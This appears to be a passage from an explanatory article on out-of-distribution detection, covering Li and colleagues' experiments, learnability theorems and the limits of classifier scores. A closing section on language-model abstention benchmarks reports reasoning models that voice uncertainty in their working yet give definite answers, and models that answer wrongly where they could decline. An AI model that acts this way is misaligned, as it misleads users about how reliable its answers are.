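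Three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also measured how much information larger networks keep. They trained a linear rule to separate known from unknown images using their features, then tested it on new images from the same sets. No real detector has this advantage, and Li and colleagues treat the rule's remaining error as the part no feature-based method can remove. The error on ImageNet-OOD was more than five points even for ViT-G/14, a giant vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data with the DINOv2 method.

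That figure is a limit only for linear rules, since a more flexible rule might find information that a linear one misses. It is also small compared with the errors of ordinary scores. Lee and Kang's linear rule, which was also trained on unknown images, reached 98.9% across their ImageNet networks, though some of that came from recognising the dataset. Large networks seem to keep most of the relevant information.

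Much of the difficulty is knowing which part of a network's features to use. For four ImageNet networks, Li and colleagues reduced the features to a limited number of main directions, using the unknown images to choose how many. This improved detection with the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average. But the useful directions depended on the test. For a small vision transformer, the 32 directions that suited ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and wildlife photographs. For networks of this size, the missing information is mostly about the unknown classes, and training on known classes can't provide it.

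### What a detector has to assume about the unknown

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) formalized this limit in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They define a problem as a pair of distributions, one of known images and one of unknown images, and the detector trains only on the known images. Detection is learnable for a family of problems if one training method gets arbitrarily close to the best possible error on every problem in the family as the training data grows.

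Training on known images alone can't guarantee the best rejection rule when known and unknown images can look the same. Suppose half of the known images and half of the unknown ones are indistinguishable, and the rest are easy to classify. Let $\alpha$ be the share of unknown images at test time. Accepting the lookalikes gives an error rate of $0.5\alpha$, and rejecting them gives $0.5(1-\alpha)$. Accepting is therefore better only when unknown images are in the minority, which a detector can't learn from known images, however many it trains on. If 80% of test images are unknown, accepting the lookalikes gives a 40% error rate, while rejecting them gives 10%.

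Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that every learnable problem must meet:

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $h$ is a rule for labelling and rejecting images, $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on known images, $R^{\text{out}}$ is its error on unknown ones, $R^{\alpha}$ is its error on the mixture, and "inf" means the lowest value any available rule can reach. In the example, the right-hand side is always zero, because accepting everything gives no error on known images and rejecting everything gives none on unknown ones. The left-hand side is 10% when $\alpha$ is 0.2 or 0.8 and 25% when it is 0.5. The condition therefore fails and learning fails with it, so no method can succeed on all possible problems, whatever network it uses.

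Fang and colleagues prove that detection can be unlearnable even when known and unknown images never coincide, if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can split into two groups in every possible way, and it is normally finite for neural networks. The proof also requires that for every image, some rule rejects it, and that some rule accepts infinitely many images. Intuitively, a finite training set leaves gaps between its images, and it doesn't show whether a gap belongs to a known class or a new one. The poodle shown to a classifier of labradors and shorthairs falls into such a gap.

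*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves matching impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unknown images. Two sets of unknown images can overlap the known ones in different places, and the best ranking for one set is then wrong for the other.

The same work also shows when detection is learnable. If a detector will face only a finite number of distributions of known images, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule comes close to the lowest possible error on both the known images and every kind of unknown image that might accompany them. Detection is also learnable, with suitable rules, when known and unknown images are at least a fixed distance apart, a condition Fang and colleagues link to tests such as CIFAR-10 against handwritten digits. They leave open whether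 detection is learnable when the unknown classes resemble the known ones, as the Hard classes in the Semantic Shift Benchmark do.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful view by relaxing the definition of learnability so that one fixed number of training images need not be enough for every problem in the family. Assuming that known and unknown images never coincide still didn't make detection learnable, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection became learnable with the added assumption of a minimum distance between the two groups, or of a limit on how abruptly the density of either group can change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data has such properties.

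These results establish a formal difference between the two tasks. A family of rules with a finite VC dimension can learn to classify known classes without any assumption about how the images are distributed, but learning to reject unknown classes requires an assumption about those classes. The theorems don't favour special training, though, since they limit ARPL+CS as much as an ordinary classifier. Fang and colleagues present some of their positive results as support for softmax and energy scores. Those results show that suitable network weights can be learned in principle, but ordinary training may not find them.

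A good classifier can also make the assumption true. Garov and Chaudhuri note that known and unknown images may be far apart in the feature space of a suitably trained network even if they are close in pixel space. A network with better features would then satisfy the distance assumption more often, which is consistent with the observed link between closed-set accuracy and open-set rejection. The theorems also concern the worst case, whereas the unknown classes in a bird survey are not chosen to fool the classifier.

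### What classifier scores measure

Li and colleagues go further and argue that scores taken from a classifier measure the wrong thing. A distance in feature space measures whether an image has unusual features, while MSP and MLS measure, roughly, whether the network is sure which known class to choose. Neither kind of score is the probability that the image came from outside the training distribution, so using them leads to both rejecting images from that distribution and accepting images from outside it.

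Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several of the 1,000 classes, and networks are rightly less certain about them. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the known images and ImageNet-OOD as the unknown ones, the AUROC of the uncertainty scores fell to about 60%. Networks can also be confident about unknown images. They were about as confident on the "striped" class from a collection of textures as on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and every score based on the logits did little better than guessing at telling the two apart.

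They then tested the usual remedies:

- **An extra output for unknown images.** They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra output. It learned to reject bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.
- **Uncertainty about the network's own weights.** They fitted a final layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept a range of plausible weights instead of one set. As the training data grew, the range narrowed and detection got worse, approaching that of a plain classifier.
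- **Outlier Exposure.** It improved rejection on most tests with new classes. On altered images of known classes, however, it lowered accuracy by more than ten points, so the network became worse at a task that many users care about more.

A model of the known images alone doesn't solve the problem either, although it has an objective of its own that has nothing to do with labels. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image $x$ is unknown are

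$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid x)}{P(\text{known} \mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{unknown})}{P(\text{known})} \times \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

A generative model estimates only $p(x \mid \text{known})$. Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers in place of images. Known values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unknown values follow one centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the score is the true density of the known values. It ranks a known value $a$ above an unknown value $b$ whenever $a$ is closer to zero. With $\Phi$ for the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, the AUROC works out at

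$$\Phi(\sqrt{2})^2 + \left(1-\Phi(\sqrt{2})\right)^2 = 85.5\%$$

If the model's centre is moved far to the left, the model describes the known values badly. Its score then falls from left to right, and the AUROC rises to $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%, the highest possible. In this example, the model that fits the known data better is worse at detecting unknown values. If the unknown values had been centred on −2, the same shift would have lowered the AUROC to 7.9%.

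The argument correctly describes what the scores measure, but a score can measure something else and still be useful if it rarely gives the wrong answer. Li and colleagues' own plot shows that MSP improves with accuracy over most of the range, and they accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their target is also broader than open-set rejection, because it includes unfamiliar-looking images of known classes.

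They recommend developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. This is hard because the odds depend on the density of unknown images, which nobody knows. Fang and colleagues proved that any such method must assume something about those images. The objection therefore also applies to specialised training, unless the training uses examples similar to the unknown classes the model will encounter, or assumptions that roughly fit them.

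### Forecasting rejection and providing it

Closed-set accuracy can predict open-set rejection very well and still be a poor substitute for it. The table illustrates this with three ordinary ResNets from Li and colleagues' tests, giving each model's false acceptance rate on ImageNet-OOD with MSP at the usual 95% threshold.

| Network | False acceptance rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 80.7 |
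| ResNet-50 | 77.4 |

Ranking the three networks by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by rejection, with the deeper networks ahead on both. The ResNet-50 is therefore the best choice of the three. But it still accepts more than three quarters of the unknown images, so a perfect correlation between accuracy and rejection doesn't mean that the most accurate network rejects unknown images well. Across 14 networks and three sets of unknown images, the average false acceptance rate with MSP was 66.5%. The DINOv2 transformer did much better on ImageNet-OOD, but it still accepted 56.2% of the unknown images with MSP and 44.8% with MLS.

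Correlations don't show this because they don't depend on the level of the scores. Subtracting 20 points from every network's AUROC would leave the correlation with accuracy unchanged. Vaze and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their ethics statement, where they call open-set models "far from perfect" and warn against relying on them alone. They also worry that research on rejection could make developers complacent about which classes their training data covers.

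### Language models

Researchers have measured the same relation in language models, where the counterpart of rejection is declining to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with no good answer, such as a dosage question that leaves out the dog's weight. More accurate models declined more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since training. Model size made almost no difference. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy but cut the rate of appropriate refusals by 24% on average. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) gave 36 models 6,000 factual questions, told them to answer only when confident, and found that models with the same share of correct answers can differ in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining.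 Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% correctly. Of the remaining questions, Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly and GPT-5 81%, or about 39 and 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but gave about 22 wrong answers per 100.

These 2025 language models show a looser link than most image classifiers do, but the two cases differ in several ways. A language model has no fixed list of known classes, and a question can be unanswerable because of a false premise or a missing detail, neither of which resembles a new species. AUROC averages over all thresholds, which removes the effect of caution, whereas these studies record what a model does under one set of instructions. A model that declines more often may therefore be more cautious but no better at telling which questions it can answer. Training that rewards correct answers can also discourage refusals. Kirichenko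 and colleagues found that reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their working and then gave a definite answer. In such cases the model has a signal for declining but doesn't act on it, while the classifier that saw only grey-legged birds never had that signal.
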